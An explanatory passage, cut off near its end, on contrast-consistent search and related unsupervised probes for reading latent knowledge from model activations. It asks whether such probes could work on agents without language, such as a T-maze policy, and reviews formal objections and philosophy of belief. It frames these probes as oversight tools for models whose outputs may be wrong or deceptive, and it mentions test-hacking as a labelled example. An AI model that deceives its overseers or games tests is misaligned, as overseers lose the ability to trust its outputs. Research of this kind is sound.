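# Whether Consistency-Based Unsupervised Probing Can Work Without Propositional Statements

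## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading from a language model's internal state whether a given statement is true. It needs no examples labeled true or false, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a way to recover what a model has learned even when its output is wrong, for instance because training rewarded imitating common misconceptions or giving answers that only looked right to human raters.

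Burns and colleagues built contrast-consistent search (CCS) for sentences, but many trained systems don't process sentences. A Go program or a navigation policy maps observations to actions and never receives a statement to negate. Such an agent may still carry information that its operators would like to read. For example, an agent that sees a cue, walks down a corridor and must then turn left or right for a reward has to store the cue as it walks. It is an open question whether some other kind of pair could serve in place of a statement and its negation for this agent, and the answer depends on what each step of CCS uses.

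### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them. These numbers are the network's activations for that input. A feature is any quantity that one can compute from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads such a quantity. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

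$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta^{\mathsf T} h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. One can picture $\theta$ as a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an input's activations lie.

The weights ordinarily come from labelled examples. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection in construction images, used 194 images to fit probes of this form to detect whether a picture shows a worker. Such images are easy to label because a person can look at them. CCS was motivated by cases where nobody knows whether a claim is true, so nobody can label it, and a probe fitted to human guesses may simply learn to reproduce them. Even when people do know the answer, labels record whether a claim is true, while the probe is meant to find whether the model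 treats it as true, and these differ wherever the model is mistaken. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, count it as an advantage of CCS that it does not assume the model's truth values agree with human labels.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The construction study tested whether the network used the information by intervening on the network. For example, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed encoded two-dimensional coordinates through networks with random, untrained weights. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates about as well as it did from a trained network.

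### From a question to a pair of activations

CCS starts from a list of yes-no questions without answers. The researcher writes each question twice, once with each answer attached, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The first version is $x^+$ and the second is $x^-$. They form a contrast pair, two inputs that must have opposite values of the feature sought. Nobody needs to know which input has which value. Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace yes and no. For the film review "I loved this movie", the two versions end in "positive" and "negative".

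The researcher then runs both versions through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations at the end of the text, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. One version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The difference in wording is a problem because a probe that detected only the final "Yes" would output 1 for every $x^+$ and 0 for every $x^-$. Its outputs would always be opposite and confident, but they would not indicate which version is true.

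To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average over all "Yes" versions and $\mu^-$ the average over all "No" versions. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that along some direction the cat question gives 5.2 for "Yes" and −5.2 for "No", while the question "Is 22+59=237?" gives 4.8 and −4.8. The group means are 5 and −5. Subtraction leaves 0.2 and −0.2 for the cats, and −0.2 and 0.2 for the sum. The sign used to follow the final word and now follows the truth. (The most prominent difference that remains need not be knowledge, of course, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.)

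Subtracting each group's mean assumes a mixture of right and wrong answers. If "Yes" were correct for every question, the mean of the "Yes" group would contain truth as well as wording, and subtracting it should remove both. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their datasets, but balancing requires labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS on unbalanced sets of proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B. CCS did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. When every training solution was incorrect, it did about as well as on a balanced set, or better. They call this result surprising, and the simple account above does not explain it.

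### The loss

The probe now assigns a probability of being true to each version, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Since there are no labels to fit, the weights come from minimising a loss with two terms. For a single pair these are

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

and the full CCS loss is their sum, averaged over all pairs.

The first term is zero exactly when the two probabilities add up to 1. It is a consistency constraint, a rule for how a feature's values on related inputs must be related, whatever those values are. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies this constraint perfectly but is useless, so the second term is there to exclude it. The second term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Burns and colleagues read it as a version of the law of excluded middle, by which every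 statement is either true or false. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would minimize the second term, but it would raise the consistency term to 1, its largest possible value.

Working the loss out by hand for the two questions above, with made-up outputs for a good probe, gives the following.

| Probe | Question | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
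| Good | Are cats mammals? | 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Good | Is 22+59=237? | 0.1 | 0.8 | (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Always 0.5 | Are cats mammals? | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | Is 22+59=237? | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The good probe has an average loss of 0.035, compared with 0.25 for the constant probe. The constant probe is more consistent, and its loss is higher only because it is less confident.

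After training, both $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so the prediction averages them:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

For the good probe, this gives 0.85 for the cats and 0.15 for the sum, so the answers are "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels.

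The confidence term does more than rule out the solution in which every probability is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each term alone, on five datasets where the full method works well. Mean accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. They also tried blocking the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of the weights and discarding directions in which the data do not vary, but this did not make up for the missing confidence term. They attribute this to salience, which is how much of the variation in the activations a feature accounts for, and so how easily an unsupervised method finds it. Pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1, they argue, favours salient features. Researchers construct contrast pairs so that little else differs within a pair, so the contrasted feature is often among the most salient.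 Where it is not, accuracy can depend on the probe's random starting point. On one dataset about whether one sentence implies another, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 starting points, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model a question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. A stronger, calibrated version of this baseline shifts the threshold so that both answers are chosen equally often. They used a probe trained with labels as an upper bound.

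Mean accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for the labelled probe. These means exclude T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Well over half of CCS's four-point advantage over prompting came from T5, which gained 12.7 points, while RoBERTa did about two points worse with CCS. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting.

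A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with quite different answer words. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, so the probe is unlikely to have merely learned which answer word tends to be right in a particular dataset. A cruder method, which takes the direction of greatest variance in the differences between paired activations and has no consistency term, reached 70.1%. This fits Schouten and Bloem's later finding about salience.

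The test closest to the method's purpose used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues preceded the real question with a series of absurdly answered ones (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the square root of banana is 42), hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most of the models were robust to this. In UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the strangeness of the prefix, rather than imitation of the errors, may have caused the drop. The stable CCS figure also comes from the part of UnifiedQA that encodes the input. In the part that generates the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The experiment is fair evidence that a probe can stay accurate when the output degrades, but weak evidence about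 models whose outputs contradict what they represent internally. Burns and colleagues did not test active deception.

Stronger unsupervised methods have since appeared. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. It scored 77.0% on school mathematics problems and 90.9% on a test based on common misconceptions, compared with 67.0% and 63.0% for CCS.

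### The claim that truth has a rare structure

The loss rewards any feature that takes opposite and confident values on the two members of a pair, whether or not that feature represents truth. To conclude that the feature does represent truth, Burns and colleagues rely on a further claim, that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". They offer this as an intuition, which their accuracy figures support indirectly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) disputes the claim with proofs and experiments.

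The claim also presupposes that a model's truth feature, if it has one, flips under negation. Logic guarantees that negating a statement flips its truth value, but not that a network's representation of that value flips too. *Represented but misread* (2026) used models that had not yet been fine-tuned, trained a probe on simple statements placing a city in a country, and applied it to negated versions. The probe separated true from false with the wrong sign because it had picked up whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning of the models, a probe trained in the same way got the sign right. The result only partly applies to CCS, since appending "No" to a question differs from putting "not" in a sentence, and since other probes on the same models classified the negated statements correctly. But it shows that whether the flip occurs is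 an empirical question, and that the answer can change with training.

Even when a probe separates true answers from false ones, its loss does not determine which end of its output means "true". Replacing every output of the good probe above with one minus that output swaps the losses of the two pairs and leaves the average at 0.035, but makes every answer wrong. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the higher score, and Canavan and colleagues later chose between the two directions in a similar way. Accuracy measured this way cannot fall below 50%, and it relies on labels for one binary choice, although Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to make that choice without labels.

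## What statements supply that an agent's states do not

When an agent reads no text, a researcher has to build contrast pairs from the inputs it does receive. The task of remembering a cue along a corridor illustrates what this involves.

The agent is in a T-shaped maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm. At the start, a lamp lights up on the left or right wall, and a reward lies in the arm on the same side. The agent can see the lamp only from the first square, and the rest of the corridor looks the same whichever side the lamp was on. An agent that reliably finds the reward must therefore carry the side along in its activations. Networks that can do this usually feed some of their activations from one step into the next. An input here is therefore the whole history of observations since the start. The operator wants a probe that reads, halfway down the corridor, whether the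 agent's activations represent the reward as being on the left.

The T-maze is a deliberately easy case. Its operator knows where the lamp was, so they can check every answer an unsupervised method gives. They could also use that knowledge to fit an ordinary labelled probe, so nobody needs an unsupervised method for this case.

### Four jobs that a statement pair does

Using a statement and its negation in CCS specifies the question, flips its answer by a known rule, keeps nearly everything else fixed, and presents the model with a claim that may be false.

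Of the things that statements supply, the question is the one that observations specify least well. The words "Are cats mammals?" establish what the two activations are about. When an agent is halfway down the corridor, its activations may encode the distance walked, the wall ahead and the side the reward is on, and nothing in the input marks one of these as the topic. Similarly, a chess position doesn't indicate whether the topic is who is winning or whether a king is safe. The researcher can specify the topic only indirectly, by choosing pairs that differ in it.

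For some features, one can change an observation so that the answer flips. Moving the lamp to the other wall moves the reward to the other arm. In chess, swapping the colours of all the pieces, turning the board round and giving the move to the other player changes a win for White into a win for Black. This holds even for positions that nobody can evaluate, which is the situation CCS was built for. But each of these operations works for only a few features, whereas "No" can follow any yes-no question. For example, no general operation on chessboards turns a position with a safe king into a similar one with an exposed king. Somebody has to find a new operation for each new feature, and one may not exist.

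The two games differ in how well their pairs hold everything else fixed. Schouten and Bloem describe the ideal pair as one whose members differ only in the feature sought, and text usually approaches this by changing a single word. The lamp pair comes fairly close to this ideal. Halfway down the corridor, the agent's current observation is identical in both episodes, so any difference in the activations must come from what the agent has retained. Text pairs are less clean because their final words differ, and CCS has to subtract the effect of that difference. The chess pair is much worse because the operation moves or recolours every piece on the board.

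Even in a lamp pair, where the inputs differ only in which side the lamp is on, three things change together in a trained agent: its memory of where the lamp was, its expectation of where the reward is and its plan for which way to turn. A probe trained on lamp pairs could be detecting any of them.

The last thing statements supply is a claim that may be false, and the maze has no equivalent. CCS pairs a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with each possible answer. The facts are the same in both versions, so one version is false, and a model that represents truth should treat the two differently. In the maze, the reward is on the left in one episode and on the right in the other, and an agent that stores the correct side both times has made no mistake. A probe trained on such pairs can recover a description of the agent's situation but not a verdict on a claim, because there is no claim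 to judge. For many purposes that description is what the operator wants, though it can still be wrong. If the operator moves the reward after the agent has passed the lamp, without the agent observing it, the activations should still encode the old side.

The missing claim also causes a problem when CCS subtracts each group's mean. In a text pair, the answer the researcher attached and the correctness of that answer vary independently. (Schouten and Bloem, extending their version of CCS to several variables at once, reproduce a related finding, that language models encode a statement's truth and its polarity, meaning whether it affirms or denies, in a shared part of the activations.) In a lamp pair, only the lamp's side varies. If, for example, the activations along some direction are 3 after a lamp on the left and −3 after a lamp on the right, then putting all the left episodes in one group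 and all the right episodes in the other gives group means of 3 and −3. Subtracting them leaves 0 everywhere, which removes the feature CCS was supposed to find. If each group instead contains equal numbers of left and right episodes, the means are 0 and the feature survives. This follows from arithmetic rather than from an experiment, but anyone who applied the published method to an agent unchanged would run into the problem.

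### The general form of the constraint

Of the four jobs, flipping the answer is the one that enters the consistency term, and it is easy to state without mentioning language. Let $T$ be a transformation that turns one input into another, $f$ a feature, and $R$ a rule that says what should happen to the feature's value. The constraint is

$$f(Tx) = R(f(x))$$

for every input $x$ in the data. Negation is one case among many.

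| Input $x$ | Transformation $T$ | Rule $R$ | Constant features that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer attached | Attach the other answer | $R(p) = 1 - p$ | 0.5 |
| T-maze episode | Put the lamp and reward on the other side | $R(p) = 1 - p$ | 0.5 |
| Chess position, valued for White from −1 to 1 | Exchange the two sides | $R(v) = -v$ | 0 |
| Go position, valued for Black | Turn the board by 90 degrees | $R(v) = v$ | Every constant |

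The last column shows how much each constraint must be supplemented to rule out constant features. A feature that always has the value $c$ satisfies a constraint whenever $R(c) = c$. For negation, this holds only at $c = 0.5$, which the confidence term in the CCS loss penalises. Rotating a Go board by a quarter turn leaves the evaluation unchanged, so every constant feature satisfies that constraint, and the researcher has to add a different requirement, for example that the feature vary between positions.

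$T$ and $R$ must also be compatible. Swapping the answer twice restores the original text, so applying $R$ twice must restore the original value. The rule $1 - p$ does this, since $1 - (1 - p) = p$, but it is correct only when there are exactly two possibilities. Suppose some mazes contain no reward. Moving everything in an empty maze to the other side gives another empty maze, and the correct probability of a reward on the left is 0 in both. These values add up to 0 instead of 1, so the constraint penalises the right answer. Lukewarm film reviews would cause the same problem when the two answers are "positive" and "negative". The chess scale avoids it because a draw has the value 0, which $R(v) = -v$ leaves unchanged.

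The consistency condition does not refer to truth. In discussing CCS, Schouten and Bloem point out that one would expect the probabilities of opposite values to add up to one for any binary variable, and that sentence truth is merely the variable people have cared about. This is why a researcher can try the method on a maze.

### Finding a concept by its shape

If truth is only one variable with a known pattern, other concepts should have patterns too. Hänni developed this idea on behalf of a team of six, in a post for the winter 2022 cohort of an alignment research training programme. A researcher writes down the relations that the values of one or more related concepts must satisfy, defines a loss that is small when those relations hold, and searches the model for features that make it small. Hänni's candidate concepts include some that have nothing to do with sentences, such as how easy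 terrain is to cross and whether another agent is an adversary. He says the framework matches one that researchers had already applied to the chess program AlphaZero, except that they knew the concept's values in advance, which he does not assume.

The framework is broader than the equation above because a relation may link three or more inputs, or several features. For example, if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first should beat the third, which no rule about pairs can express. Hänni also sketches constraints for an agent's search over moves, for conserved quantities in physics, and for preferences between lotteries.

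He compares the procedure to Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to the new terms of a theory. A toy theory might consist of three sentences: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who doesn't know the words "electron" and "charge" can give them the meanings that make the three sentences true as often as possible. CCS does this for a theory of truth with two sentences, one for each term of the CCS loss.

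Hänni points out that some convoluted meaning will probably fit the theory very well without being anything a physicist would call an electron. He suggests considering only meanings that are useful to a trained network, assuming these are mostly natural. This requires a list of the units in which the network computes, and Hänni concedes that nobody had one. In practice, the search covers every direction in the activations, including those with convoluted meanings. Researchers have since produced partial lists for language models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the best-known attempt, which used a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units. The auto-encoder had 34 million units for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half seemed interpretable when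 Claude itself interpreted them.

Another argument for expecting natural concepts rests on how many conditions a probe must meet. In ordinary probing, each label is a separate condition, so a labelled probe may need hundreds of them to locate its target. If two or three relations are enough, the concept takes very little information to specify given what the network has learned, and Hänni takes this as a sign that it is natural for the network. The argument is attractive, but it applies only if a few relations do pick out a single feature, which is still in dispute.

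The post offers a well-organised set of hypotheses but doesn't settle the matter. The team had run none of the tests it proposed, apart from experiments that predate the framework, such as CCS, and Hänni wrote that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

### Whether the agent has anything to find

A search by shape fails if the concept isn't in the network. Burns has raised a similar worry that a very capable future language model might have accurate beliefs about the world but never compute whether a given sentence is true, because its beliefs are not connected to language. He compares such a model to MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and other games, whose superhuman concepts have no link to words. He expects language models to avoid the problem, perhaps with some adjustment to prompts or training, because tracking whether the text so far is true helps a model predict what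 comes next. This reason doesn't apply to MuZero, which doesn't predict text. Representing who is winning helps MuZero play, but representing the answer to a question that only its operators care about does not.

An agent without language may have no feature corresponding to a given question. Some philosophers have made the much stronger claim that a creature without language has no beliefs at all, and hence nothing that could be true or false. They were writing about animals and infants, but their arguments do not depend on biology.

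Donald Davidson is the usual source for the view that propositional attitudes require language. Propositional attitudes are beliefs, desires and other attitudes towards something that can be true or false, such as that the reward is on the left. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) traces the view to Davidson's 1982 essay "Rational Animals", according to which a creature has propositional attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. *Davidson's Master Argument* lays out the reasoning. Having any propositional attitude requires having beliefs, beliefs require the concept of belief, and that concept requires language.

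The critique in *Davidson's Master Argument* depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. If it takes understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, then on the standard view children acquire the concept at about four, long after they start telling people where they think the ball is. They would then have beliefs without the concept, contrary to the second step. Davidson himself offered a weaker criterion, the capacity for surprise, because surprise involves noticing that the world is not as one took it to be. But five-month-old infants, who have no language, meet that criterion. In Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments, they watched one toy and then another go behind a screen, and they looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Monkeys behave similarly. The critique is less decisive on an intermediate criterion, the ability to attribute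 beliefs to others, since the paper grants that the evidence about animals is not yet compelling.

A policy that only maps histories to moves may never compare an expectation with an outcome. If Davidson was right that belief requires the capacity for surprise, a policy that never does so has no beliefs, and giving it sentences would not be the obvious way to fix that. An agent that predicts its next observation and registers the error comes closer to meeting this weaker criterion.

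Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson more charitably. On this reading, Davidson never denied that creatures without language think, and argued only that nobody could confirm that they do. That argument is similar to the practical difficulty in the T-maze, where the same difference in activations fits a memory, an expectation and a plan equally well.

José Luis Bermudez accepts that creatures without language think but holds that some thoughts are beyond them. Bermudez (2007), in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, an excerpt from his 2003 book, argues that one can think about a thought only if a sentence of a public language expresses it. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, reconstructs the consequence for negation. To think that something is not so, one has to relate the truth value of one thought to that of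 another. That means thinking about thoughts, which needs sentences, so the concept NOT needs language. Butterfill finds neither premise secure. He says Bermudez merely asserts that negation involves relating truth values, and thinking that the cat is not here doesn't seem to involve thinking about truth values in the way it involves thinking about cats. The premise that thinking about thoughts needs sentences rests on ruling out every alternative to public sentences, although Bermudez admits to having little idea what carries thought in creatures without language.

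Bermudez does allow these creatures a substitute, "protonegation", which modifies a predicate, whereas full negation modifies a whole sentence. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2024), in their work on how children learn to say "no" and "not", similarly consider whether negation combines with propositions or with predicates, and whether it operates on truth values or on sets. Predicate negation is enough for a probe in the T-maze because, with one reward and two arms, "not on the left" is equivalent to "on the right".

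The agent doesn't need to negate anything. The researcher moves the lamp, and the agent only has to end up in different states after the two histories, so the pair would be usable even if Bermudez were entirely right about NOT. Text pairs are more vulnerable, because a language model's representation may fail to flip under negation. If Bermudez is right, an agent without language will still lack a general operation that could reverse any content.

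Elisabeth Camp's work on maps helps clarify how much content a probe needs. On a coarse view, a proposition is a division of possible situations into those that fit and those that don't. Maps have propositional content in this sense, and people call them true or false. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp thinks this view makes it trivial to ask whether maps are propositional, so she compares their structure with that of sentences. Sentences apply predicates to subjects and nest inside larger sentences, while maps place markers in a space, which she argues is a different, more holistic kind of structure. She confines the argument to physical maps. Aguilera (2018) reaches a comparable conclusion about animals in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional*, and denies that their ability to draw inferences shows that their thought is propositional.

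Consistency-based probing needs only the coarse sense. The lamp pair requires that some of the agent's states correspond to mazes with the reward on the left and others to mazes with the reward on the right. The states don't need sentence-like structure for this, but such structure does matter for building pairs. A simple sentence contains one claim, which the researcher can negate, whereas a map can be wrong about the corridor, the lamp, the reward or any combination of them. The map therefore has no single opposite, and the researcher has to choose which part to reverse.

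Chalmers, writing about AI, takes a similarly permissive view. His paper, which he calls a rough draft, proposes interpreting AI systems by their "generalized propositional attitudes". These require neither a mind nor an internal language, and they include a mouse's map-like sense of places and the states of a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. His example of a probe for such states comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and fitted probes that read which tile lay on which square. When they altered the activations so that a black tile on e4 was represented as white, the network's moves changed accordingly. Chalmers also notes that such probes need correct answers, which are available for Othello boards but much harder to get in realistic settings.

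Chalmers's account of what fixes the content of a state applies to the maze. Many theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (the behaviour it drives). The state halfway down the corridor correlates with the lamp's position and drives a turn, so the first criterion favours reading it as a memory and the second as a plan. Chalmers insists that interpretation has to recover the attitude as well as the content, since it matters whether a system believes that a disaster has happened or is aiming for one. A consistency constraint does not distinguish a belief that the reward is on the left from an intention to go left, because both flip when the lamp moves.

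### A stronger method that stays with language

The stronger unsupervised method mentioned earlier, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, is called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), and one might hope to adapt it to agents instead. It assigns a label, True or False, to every example in a dataset $D$ and scores the whole set of labels:

$$U(D) = \alpha \, P(D) - I(D)$$

$I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked True. $P(D)$ measures mutual predictability, which is the total log probability that the model gives to each example's label when shown all the other examples with their labels. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the algorithm starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes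 that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on human-made or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct?) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true or a common misconception?) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

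The CCS figures are on the high side because they come from the best layer and the better of the two directions. But ICM uses its labels to train the language model itself, while CCS fits only a linear probe, so better labels don't explain the whole gap.

An example from the paper shows how language helps narrow the possible labellings. It uses four claims, which are that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Consistency requires one True and one False within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can predict the label for honesty from the label for correct code, which leaves two. Because it has also learned what "harmless" and "True" mean, it favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are the harmless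 options. Two pairs of T-maze episodes also leave four labellings, but a maze policy cannot take in a labelled example and has no output that means True, so it cannot narrow them further.

The check for contradictions is the part of ICM that would transfer to an agent, but it seems to contribute less than mutual predictability, which the ICM paper credits with most of the method's success. Without the check, the best accuracy often held up, though results varied more between runs. The exception was Alpaca, where the algorithm almost always gave every example the same label. One could imitate mutual predictability for an agent by fitting a probe to all the labels but one and testing whether it predicts the one left out. However, the score would be high for any labelling that the activations separate cleanly, whether the labels tracked the reward, the lamp or the colour of the floor.

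## Why a consistency constraint does not single out knowledge

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that many labellings unrelated to knowledge also achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. This result is the basis of the arbitrary-feature objection, that features unrelated to knowledge satisfy a consistency constraint as well as knowledge does. The proof does not depend on the inputs being sentences, so anyone who wants to probe an agent this way has to answer the objection too.

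### Two theorems about the loss

Take any way of sorting the questions into two classes, and write $h(q)$ for the class of question $q$, which is either 0 or 1. The sorting might follow the correct answers, but it might equally follow the number of letters in the question or a series of coin tosses. Now define a probe that outputs $h(q)$ on the "Yes" version of each question and $1 - h(q)$ on the "No" version. For this probe the two terms of the loss are

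$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence term vanishes because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h + 1 - (1 - h)) = h$. So for every possible sorting of the questions, some probe reports that sorting and has the lowest loss there is. This is Theorem 1. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach the minimum.)

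The probe in this proof has to combine $h$ with the attached answer. It outputs 1 when $h$ is 1 and the answer is "Yes", and also when $h$ is 0 and the answer is "No". A quantity like $h$, which has the same value on both versions of a question, violates the constraint by itself, since a probe that outputs 1 on both has a consistency loss of 1. A network may or may not compute the combination of $h$ and the answer.

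Theorem 2 covers probes that are less than fully confident. Given any trained probe and any target labelling $g$, we replace both outputs with one minus their value only on questions where the probe disagrees with $g$. On those questions, the quantity inside the consistency term changes from $p^+ + p^- - 1$ to $1 - p^+ - p^-$, which has the same square.

The confidence term needs a correction first. As Burns and colleagues wrote it, the term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, so a probe forced to give the same output everywhere does best at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version:

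$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\}^2$$

Replacing both outputs with one minus their value only reorders these four numbers, so the loss stays the same. The probe now predicts $g$, except for exact ties at 0.5.

The two earlier questions, about cats and about 22+59=237, illustrate both versions of the loss. The correct probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the cats, and 0.1 and 0.8 for the sum. Flipping the probe's answers to one question or both produces the other three labellings.

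| Answer on cats | Answer on the sum | Average loss, original | Average loss, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (correct) | No (correct) | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| Yes (correct) | Yes (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No (wrong) | No (correct) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | 0.035 | 0.02 |

The original loss favors answering "No" to both because it is biased towards low outputs, regardless of the questions' content. The symmetric loss does not favor any answer.

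Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems show that an optimal probe exists for every labelling, but not that a linear probe can express that labelling or that training would find it. The solution that training finds depends on the method's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Those biases could favour knowledge, but they see no theoretical reason to expect this.

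### The same argument for other constraints

The proof uses negation only through the rule $1 - p$, so we can ask what happens with any constraint of the form $f(Tx) = R(f(x))$. Farquhar and colleagues don't address this question. The following derivation is elementary, and no experiment has tested it.

Applying $T$ repeatedly to an input produces a group of linked inputs. For negation, or for moving the lamp to the other wall, the group has two members. One member can take any allowed value, and the constraint then fixes the values of the rest of its group. It doesn't restrict any other group, because $T$ never leads from one group to another. This leaves one free choice per group, so with two allowed values and $N$ separate pairs, $2^N$ labellings satisfy the constraint perfectly. For ten pairs of T-maze episodes, there are 1,024 such labellings. One is right about the reward in every episode,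 one is wrong in every episode, and the other 1,022 are right about some pairs and wrong about others.

(An input that $T$ leaves unchanged is an exception, since its value must satisfy $v = R(v)$. This is how the empty maze ended up with a forced and incorrect value of 0.5.)

Larger groups leave fewer choices. With 24 inputs and two allowed values, the numbers are as follows.

| Inputs in each linked group | Number of groups | Labellings that satisfy the constraint |
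|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 |

If the feature is a real number instead of a yes or no, the constraint leaves one number free in each group. So the objection is strongest against constraints that link inputs in small separate groups, and it weakens as the groups grow. Constraints on how a value changes over time are more promising in this respect because they can link long chains of states.

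Machine learning already had a similar impossibility result. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates tracks one independent cause of the data, for example one coordinate for an object's colour and another for its size. Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no unsupervised method can guarantee such a representation for arbitrary data with two or more independent causes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains the idea behind the proof. Two sets of hidden causes, each a mixture of the other, can generate exactly the same distribution of observations, so a representation that disentangles one set must entangle the other. For example, if two independent normal variables have equal variance, turning the axes by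 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and normal, and more data would not help to tell the two pairs apart.

The theorem covers only statistically independent causes, but *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests that a similar result should hold for dependent ones. The theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data have structure and a learning method may naturally settle on the right solution.

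Farquhar and colleagues call their result analogous to Locatello's disentanglement theorem. The comparison seems right, but Locatello's learner sees only unpaired observations, while CCS sees contrast pairs. The *Commentary* concludes that success requires inductive biases or some supervision, explicit or implicit, and contrast pairs are arguably implicit supervision, since somebody had to know which inputs have opposite values. CCS therefore starts with more information than the theorem allows for, and Farquhar and colleagues show that its loss still fails to pick out one labelling.

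### What a linear probe rules out

The probes in the theorems can output anything, whereas CCS trains a linear probe. We can use a counting argument, again a derivation, to determine how much this restriction helps.

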